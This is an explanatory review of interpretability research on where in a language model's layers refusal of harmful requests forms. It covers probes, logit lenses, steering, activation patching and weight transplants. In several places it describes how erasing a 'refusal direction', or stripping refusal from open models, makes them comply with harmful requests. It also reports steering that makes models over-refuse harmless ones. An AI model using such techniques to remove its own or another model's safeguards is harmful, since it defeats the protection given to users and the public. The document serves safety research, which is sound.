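# At what depth language models decide to refuse, and whether that holds across scale

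## How a prompt passes through a model's layers, and what "deciding to refuse" can mean

Refusal is a chat model's behavior of declining a request instead of carrying it out. Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text, which yields a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions and to turn down requests for help with crimes, weapons or abuse, which yields an instruct model. Users see only the resulting refusal, which usually opens with an apology or "I cannot", but the model goes through dozens of layers of computation before it produces the first word. Researchers with access to the internal states can inspect and alter what passes from one layer to the next to study how far through the layers a refusal takes shape. Anyone who wants to catch a harmful request early, or to correct a model that refuses harmless ones, has to know which layers to look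 at.

### From the request to the first word

In an example from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), a user asks Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house. The model answers "I cannot fulfill your request" and then explains why.

Llama-2-7B-Chat is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current chat models. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The software also wraps the request in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The last tokens the model processes before answering are therefore template markers rather than the user's words.

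Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in a model of this size. One such vector runs through the whole stack of layers at every token position, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Let $x_\ell$ stand for the residual stream at one position as it enters layer $\ell$. A layer (or block) makes two additions, one from an attention step and one from a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP:

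$$x_\ell^{\text{attn}} = x_\ell + a_\ell, \qquad x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell^{\text{attn}} + m_\ell$$

Attention supplies $a_\ell$ and is the only step that moves information between positions, always from earlier ones to later ones. The MLP supplies $m_\ell$ and works on one position at a time. In the burglary request, "break into" and "house" come well before the end of the prompt, so whatever the early layers compute at those positions can affect the answer only after attention carries it to the end.

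After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities, and the software picks the next token from them. The model makes such a prediction at every position, but only the one at the end of the text determines what comes next. The answer boundary is the position from which the model predicts the first word of the visible answer. In a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, it lies after the reasoning. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) takes many of its measurements at the answer boundary.

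The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model through all its layers again to produce the next one. The first token may reveal little about whether the model is refusing, since a helpful answer can also begin with "I". *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, opened 87 of its 91 refusals in one test with "I'm sorry, but I". The word that signals the refusal in that opening, "sorry", is the third token.

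### Layer depth and token depth

Models differ in how many layers they have, so a bare layer number means little. Weng and colleagues put their models on a common scale by dividing a layer's index by the index of the last layer:

$$d_\ell = \frac{\ell}{L-1}$$

A layer's relative depth is its index divided by $L-1$, where $L$ is the number of layers and the count starts at 0, so the first layer has depth 0 and the last has depth 1. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so its layer 16 has a relative depth of 16/31, or 0.52, just past the middle. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, so its layer 16 has a relative depth of only 16/79, or 0.20, and the layer closest to 0.52 is layer 41. Two papers that both place an event "at layer 16" may therefore be describing very different parts of the network.

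Studies also number layers differently. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) numbers them from 1, which puts layer 16 of 32 at a relative depth of 15/31, or 0.48. The shift is only one layer, about 0.03 in a 32-layer model, and should not matter much when the disagreement is between the middle of a network and its end. More importantly, two models may not do the same work at the same relative depth.

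In the safety literature, "depth" can also mean token depth, the distance into the written answer. When Qi and colleagues call safety training "shallow", they mean that it changes a model's behavior mainly over the first few tokens of the answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of their harmful test requests. When they started the answers of the base model, which has had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) uses "shallow" in the same sense, and the title of *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) refers to any point in the answer, not any layer.

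The model runs through every layer for each token, so layer depth and token depth are separate axes. A refusal could depend on the first three tokens of the answer and still form in the last five layers, or in the first five. "Shallow" also has other meanings. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) uses it for refusal that depends on a few components, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses it for behavior that is easy to remove with an edit. Neither meaning specifies which layers those components are in.

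### Three things "decided" can mean

When a model refuses a harmful request, it computes the refusal somewhere between layer 0 and the last layer. Researchers who say where the model "decides" to refuse may mean any of three events.

The weakest sense of "deciding to refuse" is harmfulness recognition, which means that the model's internal state contains information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. "Recognition" is a strong word for this, because it requires only that an outside observer can extract the information.

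A stronger claim is that the state at a given layer favors refusal words. If the model skipped the remaining layers and answered from this one, "sorry" or "cannot" would be more likely than "sure" or "here". Weng and colleagues use the term refusal writing for what a layer does when its addition pushes the state toward refusal words and away from compliance words.

The most demanding meaning of "deciding to refuse" is commitment. A model has committed by a given layer if changing the evidence of harm in its internal state from that layer onward no longer changes whether it refuses. A model that has committed to refusing would still refuse if someone replaced that evidence with evidence that the request was innocent.

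These events can occur far apart in one model. Howard and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. A simple classifier could tell ten categories of harm apart from the state after the first layer, with an average score of 0.903, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.937 at layer 22. The word "sorry" was not the leading candidate at layer 18 in any of 17 refusals, but it led in 14 of them at layer 22 and in all 17 by layer 23. So the kind of harm was readable at relative depth 0, and the apology took the lead at about 0.81 to 0.85. The comparison is a little loose because the classifier sorted harmful requests by type and did not separate them from harmless ones, and because the "sorry" readings come from a point where the model had already written "I'm". Howard and colleagues also say that their readings do not locate a causal decision point, so they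 did not measure commitment.

Reblitz-Richardson tried to measure where a model commits to refusing, using pairs of closely matched requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's funds and one about managing them honestly. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing harmful content with harmless content in the internal state consistently lowered an internal measure of refusal in the layers below 15, but no longer did so by layer 16. Adding evidence of harm at layer 16 still pushed the model toward refusal, so its commitment ran in only one direction. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, replacing harmful content with harmless content still lowered the measure at layer 16. The OLMo result rests on the internal measure alone, because that model refused only about 17% of even the most harmful requests in the test.

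Later layers can still change the outcome after a harm signal becomes readable. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports a score of 0.946 for separating harmful from harmless requests at layer 16 of one model. Yet skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into compliance in six cases, and running a layer that the model would otherwise have skipped turned compliance into a refusal in one. This shows that the refusals depended on later layers, but not that the model had yet to commit to refusing, because skipping a layer removes computation and leaves the evidence of harm unchanged. A model could be past the point where new evidence matters and still need its late layers to produce the words.

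### The instruments

The plainest way to test for recognition is a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on internal states from requests labeled harmful or harmless:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x_\ell + b)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers usually train a probe at each layer and report its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A high AUC cannot show that the model uses the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed this on artificial tasks, where probes recovered properties that the network did not need, including one that the experimenters had distributed at random.

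Harm probes can also mistake alarming vocabulary for harm. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and found that they flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Its probes also failed on unfamiliar data in much the same way whether the states came from the first, middle or last layer. The state after the first layer holds little beyond the words themselves, so a probe that seems to detect harm there may only be detecting words that are common in harmful requests.

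For the question of which words lead, the standard tool is the logit lens. It comes from a 2020 blog post about GPT-2, *interpreting GPT*, by a writer who goes by nostalgebraist. The model's true output is the unembedding of $x_\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add. The lens leaves out the later additions and unembeds the state as it stands:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(x_\ell)\, W_U$$

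LayerNorm is a rescaling step that the model applies before its own unembedding. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist saw nonsense or crude guesses in the early layers and often a fair guess at the next word by the middle. Weng and colleagues turn the lens into a refusal score by comparing a list $R$ of refusal tokens with a list $C$ of compliance tokens, where $z_r$ and $z_c$ are the lens's scores for each token:

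$$\text{RES}(x) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(x)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(x)}$$

They measure how much one attention or MLP addition contributes to refusal by how much it changes this score. The lens cannot show information that the state holds in some form other than a guess at the next word. When nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a sentence that called for repeating the word "plasma", the word appeared in the lens only in the last few layers, although the model must have carried it in some form all along.

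Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found worse problems. On some models the logit lens mostly returned the input word, and even where it worked it favored certain words that the final output did not. Layers do not all encode things in the same way, so a matrix built for the last layer can misread an earlier one. The tuned lens corrects for this with a small translator for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

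$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(x_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Belrose and colleagues leave the model untouched and train each translator to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final output. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions before layer 21 and the logit lens did not, so the choice of lens alone can change the measured depth by many layers. But the tuned lens cannot distinguish a prediction the model has already formed from one the translator computes itself. A translator trained on conversations full of refusals might learn to map signs of harm to "sorry", and output "sorry" at a layer where the model has not yet formed a refusal.

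Probes and lenses describe a model's state without changing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, sharply distinguishes these descriptions, which establish correlations, from interventions, which can support causal claims. Two kinds of intervention are most common in work on refusal.

Steering starts from a direction in the space of internal states. The usual recipe is to average the states over a set of harmful requests, average them over a set of harmless ones, and subtract:

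$$v_\ell = \text{mean}(x_\ell \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(x_\ell \mid \text{harmless})$$

The result can serve two purposes, as *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) sets out. How far a state lies along $v_\ell$ is a measure of readable harm, much like a probe's score. Changing the state along $v_\ell$ while the model runs tests whether the direction affects refusal:

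$$x_\ell' = x_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues did this in 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga. Erasing it made them refuse harmful requests much less often.

They called it the "refusal direction", which has caused some confusion. They computed it from harmful and harmless requests rather than refused and answered ones, so by construction it is a harmfulness direction. They computed candidates at many layers and positions, then picked the one with the strongest effect on refusal. *HARC* (2026) computes separate directions for harmfulness, from the user's instruction, and refusal, from the template tokens after it, and finds that their similarity varies by layer.

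Finding the layer where steering works best does not show that the model itself decides to refuse at that layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives a reason for caution from the related problem of editing facts stored in a model. Knowing the layers where researchers had traced a fact barely helped predict the layers where editing it worked best.

Activation patching comes closest to a test of commitment. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out the steps. Pick two prompts that differ in one respect, say a harmful request and a harmless twin. Run the model on the source prompt and save its internal states. Run it on the target prompt, overwrite the state at one layer $\ell$ and position $t$ with the saved one, and let the model finish:

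$$x_{\ell,t}^{\text{target}} \leftarrow x_{\ell,t}^{\text{source}}, \qquad \text{effect} = S(\text{patched run}) - S(\text{target run})$$

$S$ is the outcome the researcher chooses to measure, such as a refusal score or the written answer. If inserting a state from the harmful run makes the model refuse the harmless request, that state is sufficient for refusal. If inserting a state from the harmless run stops the model from refusing the harmful request, the state it replaced was necessary. The two tests can disagree when either of two components is enough to produce a refusal, because replacing only one changes nothing and so each looks unnecessary.

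Copying the state at every position from one run into another would reproduce the source run's outcome at any layer, because the later layers would have nothing else to work from. A test of commitment therefore has to copy less, perhaps one position or only the part of the state that encodes harm. Even then, patching can only show the effects of differences between the chosen prompts, and it can understate a component's importance when others compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where backup components restored about 70% of the missing effect.

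### Three views of where refusal happens

One view is that refusal is determined in the middle layers and that the later layers mostly put it into words. This view is appealing largely because Arditi and colleagues found in experiments that a single direction from a single layer was enough to produce refusals.

Weng and colleagues argue for a rival view, that the model recognizes harm in its early layers and produces the refusal in its late layers, as two separate operations. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that when a model refuses, the accompanying change in its internal state is nearly orthogonal to the harm signal and grows toward the late layers.

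Others hold that no single layer decides, because a refusal is the sum of many small contributions. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson needed 67 attention heads (the parallel units inside the attention steps) to account for 80% of the heads' refusal-specific contribution.

Some of this disagreement is only about the word "decide". In a single model, the prompt's harmfulness could be detectable at a relative depth of 0.1, the outcome fixed at 0.5, and "sorry" the most likely next token at 0.8. The model would then decide to refuse in the middle layers if "decide" means committing to the outcome, but in the late layers if it means choosing the words.

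Experiments can test some of the points on which these views disagree. One test is to replace the evidence of harm at a relative depth of 0.7. The model should still refuse if the middle layers settle the decision, but not if the late layers still use that evidence. Experiments could also test whether the late MLP additions that favor refusal words help make the decision or only express it. If no single layer decides, the model should still refuse when any one layer is knocked out. The few reversals in *SafeDepth* suggest that it sometimes doesn't, though those requests may have been borderline. Results from a 32-layer model may not hold for an 80-layer one, where the point of commitment could stay near layer 16, move to layer 41, or spread over many more layers.

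## The view that refusal is settled in the middle layers

If the middle layers settle whether a model refuses, a change in those layers should be enough to cause or prevent a refusal, and the later layers should mostly determine the wording of the response. The first strong evidence for this came from Arditi and colleagues in 2024, although they were studying whether a single direction controls refusal, not the depth at which a model decides.

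### One direction from one layer

Arditi and colleagues computed a harmful-minus-harmless direction at every layer, but only at the template tokens after the user's request, when the model has processed all of it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has five such tokens and 32 layers, which gives 160 candidate directions, so they needed a way to pick one.

Generating full answers for every candidate would have been slow, so they used a proxy. Each model tends to open its refusals with the same one or two tokens. If $P_R$ is the total probability that the model gives those tokens as the first word of its answer, the proxy is the log-odds of refusal:

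$$\log \frac{P_R}{1-P_R}$$

For Llama-3, the only token on the list was "I", as in "I cannot". Arditi and colleagues erased each direction and measured how low the proxy fell on harmful requests. They also added each direction and checked whether the proxy rose far enough on harmless requests. They discarded any direction whose removal noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless requests, and from the rest chose the one whose removal lowered the proxy most.

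Erasing the winning direction cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%. The model could still repeat a refusal sentence when asked to, so it had not simply lost the ability to produce refusal phrases.

The erasure covered every layer, so it can't show at what depth refusal is decided. Adding the direction is more informative, because Arditi and colleagues did this only at the layer the direction came from, and it made models refuse harmless requests. They also tried subtracting the direction at that layer alone. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this was layer 12, at a relative depth of 0.39, and refusals again fell to 1%. The twenty layers of computation that remained after the change did not restore the refusals. This is roughly what one would expect if the later layers only carry out a decision passed on from the middle layers.

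### The rule that leaves out the last fifth

The search had one more condition. A candidate's layer index $\ell$ had to satisfy

$$\ell < 0.8L$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. In a 32-layer model this bars layers 26 to 31, and in an 80-layer model it bars the last 16.

Arditi and colleagues had a good reason for the rule. They wanted a direction for a concept rather than a word, and the rule helps with that. Close to the output, the difference between harmful and harmless states may be little more than the direction that the unembedding matrix turns into "I" or "As". Erasing that direction would stop the model from saying those words. The proxy counts only those words, so it would score the direction highly even if the model's judgment of the request had not changed.

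But the rule also excludes the last fifth of the network from the search, which is part of the region where, on the rival account, the refusal is written. The other conditions probably rule out the first few layers too. Attention has had little chance by then to carry anything from the request to the template tokens, so a direction from those layers is unlikely to induce refusal. The search was therefore likely to select a layer near the middle. Even layers picked at random from the first four-fifths of the network would have an average relative depth of about 0.4.

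The layers chosen by the search average 0.54 of model depth across the 13 models, with a range from 0.27 to 0.78. Twelve are at 0.67 or below, so the choices did not generally cluster near the cutoff. The exception is Qwen 72B, where the search chose layer 62 and the last layer allowed was 63, so the best direction in that model may well lie beyond the cutoff. In the other twelve models, the results do not rule out a second group of effective directions in the excluded layers, and the reason for excluding them suggests that there would be one. The search supports the claim that middle layers contain directions that control refusal, but not the stronger claim that they contain the best ones.

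### A band of "safety layers"

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They looked for the layers where a model starts to treat malicious queries differently from ordinary ones in four chat models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

The first step compares the model's internal vectors for two queries without altering the model. It computes their cosine similarity at each layer, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors for any two queries on different subjects will differ somewhat, so the layers of interest are those where a malicious query and an ordinary one differ more than two ordinary ones do. Li, Yao and colleagues found that this separation begins in a run of consecutive layers in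 the middle of the network.

This is consistent with the finding that probes can read harm-related information from the first layer. A trained probe can pick out a small component of the state and ignore the rest, while cosine similarity compares whole vectors. The similarity method should therefore detect harm-related information only once that information accounts for a large part of the difference between two states, which may be many layers after a probe can first detect it.

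The second step finds the edges of the band by intervening on the model. Li, Yao and colleagues scaled the weights of a candidate band up or down and measured over-refusal, or how often the model turned down harmless questions. If a band matters for refusal, changing its strength should change that rate. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on protecting models from harmful fine-tuning, reports that by this method the band covers layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Counted from 0, those are relative depths of 0.19 to 0.39 and 0.19 to 0.45. Both bands end before the halfway point, so "middle" describes them only loosely.

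Further training on new data often weakens a model's refusals. Li, Yao and colleagues then froze the weights in the bands during such training, and the models lost less of their safety while still learning the new task. This suggests that the bands store something refusal depends on. But when Wei and colleagues froze only the individual weights they had identified as critical for safety, it did not prevent the loss of safety.

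Arditi and colleagues chose directions from layers 12 and 14 in the same two Llama models, which are the upper ends of the two bands. This surprisingly good match could be a coincidence, but the two groups used different data and measurements.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026) partly replicated this work in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They reasoned that a genuine safety region should be the same whichever set of harmful queries is used to find it. Their similarity comparison on ten datasets supported a consistent set of layers. In the second step, however, they could not reproduce the over-refusal result using a GPT-4-based judge, and three different datasets did not lead to a single band. The separation in the middle layers therefore looks fairly solid, but precise boundaries such as "6 to 12" do not.

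Other work on fine-tuning mostly points to the same part of the network. *Panacea* (2025) compares several papers on Llama-2-7B, and most of them find the early and middle layers most important for safety, although one found the later layers more important than the earlier ones. Some of this is weak evidence about depth. In one experiment, disabling the first ten layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat almost completely broke its safety behavior. But every later layer depends on the output of those ten, so removing them would probably disrupt refusal wherever the model decides on it.

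### Moving weights from one model to another

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) asked which of a model's weights are responsible for its refusals. They took two models with the same architecture, only one of which was trained for safety, and copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other. Then they counted how many refusals transferred.

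They did this with two pairs of models. The first donor was RealSafe-R1-7B, a model trained on about 15,000 safety examples, and its recipient was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both have 28 layers. The second donor was saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-tuned version of Llama, and its recipient was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The test prompts were 30 harmful requests from each of three benchmarks, all of which the donor refused and the recipient answered. On each benchmark, an unmodified recipient should therefore refuse about 0 of the 30 requests, and a complete copy of the donor should refuse about 30.

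Refusals out of 30, on TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench in that order:

| Weights copied from the donor | RealSafe pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |

The clearest result is that MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in every comparison. In the RealSafe pair, MLP weights also transferred over-refusal. The model with the donor's MLP weights refused 11 of 30 harmless requests, while the model with the donor's attention weights refused none.

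Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers. Starting with the unmodified recipient, they added whichever block produced the most refusals, then the next best, until they had copied every block. They ran this search six times, once for each combination of pair and benchmark, and layers 8 to 11 came first every time. That block spans relative depths of 0.30 to 0.41 in the 28-layer models and 0.26 to 0.35 in the 32-layer ones. In Llama, it falls within the band that Li, Yao and colleagues had reported for a closely related model.

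The block ranked first in all six searches, but the margins were tiny. In four searches it won by a single refusal, for example 7 against 6 and 10 against 9. In the other two it tied with other blocks, and Zong and colleagues broke the tie by counting safe answers that weren't refusals. On SGXSTest in the Llama pair, no block produced any refusals on its own.

They repeated the test with 100 harmful requests for the RealSafe pair. Layers 8 to 11 again produced the most refusals, with 13, but layers 20 to 23 were close behind with 11. Copying all the MLP weights produced 61, so the leading block accounted for about a fifth of the full effect. When blocks were added one at a time, the count reached 64 with six of the seven and fell to 61 with the seventh, so their contributions are not simply additive.

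The comparison between halves also fits poorly with the middle-layer view. In the larger test, the second half of the RealSafe model transferred 44 refusals and the first half only 24. When Zong and colleagues copied both the attention and MLP weights of five consecutive layers, they got 8 refusals whether the layers came from the beginning, the middle or the end. In the Llama pair, nearly all of the effect came from the first half, although the same block was best in both pairs.

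The experiment shows something that steering cannot. When the researchers changed only layers 8 to 11, the recipient began refusing some requests, even though its later layers had none of the donor's safety training. For those requests, the later layers could already turn a change in the middle layers into a refusal.

### Whether the best layer to intervene is the layer that decides

Most of this evidence comes from changing a model and observing the effect. The main objection to the middle-layer view is that the layer where a change works best may not be the layer where the model decides to refuse. The finding about edited facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* is one reason to take this objection seriously.

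If adding a direction at some layer turns an answer into a refusal, the outcome was still open at that layer, not settled. The addition worked at layer 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the outcome was not yet fixed there, but it could have become fixed at layer 13 or layer 30. In Qwen 72B, the addition worked at layer 62 of 80, a relative depth of 0.78. If that model had settled on answering by the halfway point, the addition should have come too late to change the outcome.

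The objection can also explain why steering works well in the middle layers. A good steering layer must come after the model has gathered its evidence of harm into a usable form, but early enough for later layers to act on that evidence. Such a layer would come before the decision, wherever the decision is made. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chosen direction came from the first template token after the request, four positions before the answer boundary. In a normal run, attention would still have to carry that information forward before it could affect the first word of the answer.

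The wording of the forced refusals also fits this reading. With the direction added, Gemma-7B-IT refused to list some present continuous verbs on the grounds that this would be "illegal and unethical". The model responded as if the request were harmful, which suggests that the direction supplied false evidence of harm and left the decision to later layers. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Zong and colleagues say their transplants show where safety-relevant information is stored, but not how the model computes with it.

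Those who hold the middle-layer view can answer that steering is a crude intervention. It adds the whole average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests at every token position, which may overturn a decision that would stand in a normal run. Success at layer 62 would then be weak evidence about when Qwen 72B normally decides. This objection seems right, but it also applies to the steering results from the middle layers.

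Three methods with different weaknesses point to similar layers. Comparing similarities does not disturb the model, and moving weights does not push its states along a direction chosen in advance. In Llama models of about 8 billion parameters, the three methods give layers 6 to 12, layer 12, and layers 8 to 11. Unrelated flaws would be unlikely to produce such similar results. Still, all three methods could be detecting where harm becomes prominent in the model's state, which could happen by the middle of the network even if refusal is written late.

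Testing when a model commits to refusing would separate the two views. The best support for the middle-layer view is therefore Reblitz-Richardson's finding that Llama-3.1-8B had committed to refusing by layer 16, since that finding does not depend on locating the layer where steering works best. But OLMo-3-7B showed no such commitment at layer 16.

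## The view that harm is recognized early and refusal is written late

Harmful requests are usually distinguishable from harmless ones by the middle of a network. According to the two-stage account, the later layers then turn the early layers' information about harm into the words of a refusal.

### Early classifiers and late refusal words

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of this account in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. They trained two deliberately weak classifiers on the model's state at the last prompt token after each layer. One classifier was linear, and the other was a neural network with a single layer of 100 units. They tested models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The classifiers did little better than guessing on the raw token vectors that enter layer 0. After layer 0 they separated malicious from normal requests with close to 80%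 accuracy, and a few layers later with more than 95%. The results were about the same for base models and chat models.

The jump after a single layer is less impressive than it sounds, because the classifiers had no information about the request until attention brought some of its words to the last position. The classifiers could also have relied on differences in style, since the malicious requests came from published benchmarks and the normal ones from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, shows how easily this can happen. Requests in AdvBench, one of the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues used, end with a full stop, while instructions in a common set of harmless prompts mostly do not. A classifier that looked only at the final punctuation could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly.

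Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to study the later layers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the lens produced meaningless tokens in the first few layers. Around layers 16 to 24, at relative depths of 0.52 to 0.77, it produced emotional words, which were negative for malicious requests and positive for normal ones. In the last layer, the opening tokens of a refusal or an answer replaced these words. The emotional words did not appear in the base model's middle layers. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the model learns the early distinction between malicious and normal requests in pretraining, and that safety training links this distinction to negative words, which later layers refine into a refusal.

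They also measured how uniform these middle-layer readings were. At each layer, they found the five tokens that appeared most often among the lens's top five guesses, then averaged the share of malicious requests for which each one appeared. A score of 1 would mean the same five guesses for every request. Llama-2-13B-Chat averaged 0.81 over eight layers, while Vicuna-7B, which complied with malicious requests more often, averaged 0.25. Across seven models, the correlation between this score and compliance with malicious requests was -0.52, which is weak evidence from so few models. A model that nearly always refuses in the same words could also score high only because its readings are already converging on those words.

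The emotional words are hard to assign to either of the two stages. A negative word at layer 20 could be the start of a refusal or the harm signal in a form the lens can detect.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

To tell those two apart, researchers need cases where a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, and a well-trained model rarely does either. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such mistakes from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. They compared the models' states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers.

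At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model went on to answer lay closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, the same requests lay closer to the harmless requests that the model had answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The model seems to detect harm at the first position and determine its response by the second.

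*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises a counterargument in its summary. The model may have misjudged the harmfulness of the requests it got wrong. The second position could then still represent harm, but with errors, and the response would follow from that misjudgment.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with steering. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone could not distinguish them. They therefore described the request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, instead of asking the model to carry it out. The model was to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so the answer that signaled harm was an agreeable word rather than one that resembled a refusal.

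In the paper's example, a user wanted to make a cake, and the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". When the user wanted to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

The change to "Certainly" is hard to explain as a push toward refusal words, because that would have favored "No". The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because a push toward negative words would keep the answer to the cake question at "No" even if the model's judgment had shifted somewhat toward harm. The result on the bomb question suggests that such a push exists.

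Reblitz-Richardson later retested the causal result, which held in some models but failed a stricter test in at least one. Adding a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it flipped 23% at first, but none once Reblitz-Richardson fixed the steering strength and added a random direction for comparison. In that test, the harm direction pushed replies slightly toward "safe".

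Zhao and colleagues also report that the harm and refusal directions are close to perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Reblitz-Richardson measured 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Such low values can arise without any difference in concept, although they are often cited as evidence that harm and refusal are separate concepts. In four small chat models, Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from the words of the prompt and another from its last token, using the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests for both. The two directions were about 73° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.3, but each separated harmful from harmless requests well at the other's positions, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99.

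Models that no longer refuse provide better evidence that recognizing harm is separate from refusing. Llorente-Saguer tested variants of chat models from which other developers had removed the refusal behavior. Probes detected harm about as well in these variants as in the original models, with AUCs that differed by at most 0.003, so what the probes detect does not depend on the model going on to refuse.

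These experiments separate harm from refusal by token position, not by layer, and their comparison across positions averages over the middle layers. The closest result on layer depth is from *HARC*, where the harm and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and least similar in layers 20 to 28. Those later layers are at relative depths of 0.65 to 0.90, about where refusal is written in the two-stage account.

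### A score for what each layer writes

Weng and colleagues measured the two stages layer by layer. They used their refusal evidence score (RES), which compares refusal words with compliance words through the logit lens. A score of 0 means the two lists are equally likely, and a score of 3 means the refusal words are about 20 times as likely. Each list has eight entries. The refusal list includes "I", "sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and the compliance list includes "Sure", "Here", "First" and "Step".

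The refusal writing score, or RWS, is the change in RES when an attention step (A) or an MLP step (M) adds its output to the residual stream:

$$\text{RWS}_\ell^A = \text{RES}(x_\ell^{\text{attn}}) - \text{RES}(x_\ell), \qquad \text{RWS}_\ell^M = \text{RES}(x_{\ell+1}) - \text{RES}(x_\ell^{\text{attn}})$$

A layer might raise refusal words for every prompt, harmful or not. To cancel out such general shifts, they average the score over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones, where $U$ stands for either A or M:

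$$\Delta\text{RWS}_\ell^U = \overline{\text{RWS}}_{\ell,\,\text{harmful}}^U - \overline{\text{RWS}}_{\ell,\,\text{harmless}}^U$$

Invented numbers for a single MLP step, with two words on each list, show how this works:

| Prompt and moment | "sorry" | "cannot" | "Sure" | "Here" | RES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, before the MLP | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | -1.0 |
| Harmful, after the MLP | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
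| Harmless, before the MLP | 0 | -1 | 2 | 1 | -2.0 |
| Harmless, after the MLP | 0.5 | -0.5 | 2 | 1 | -1.5 |

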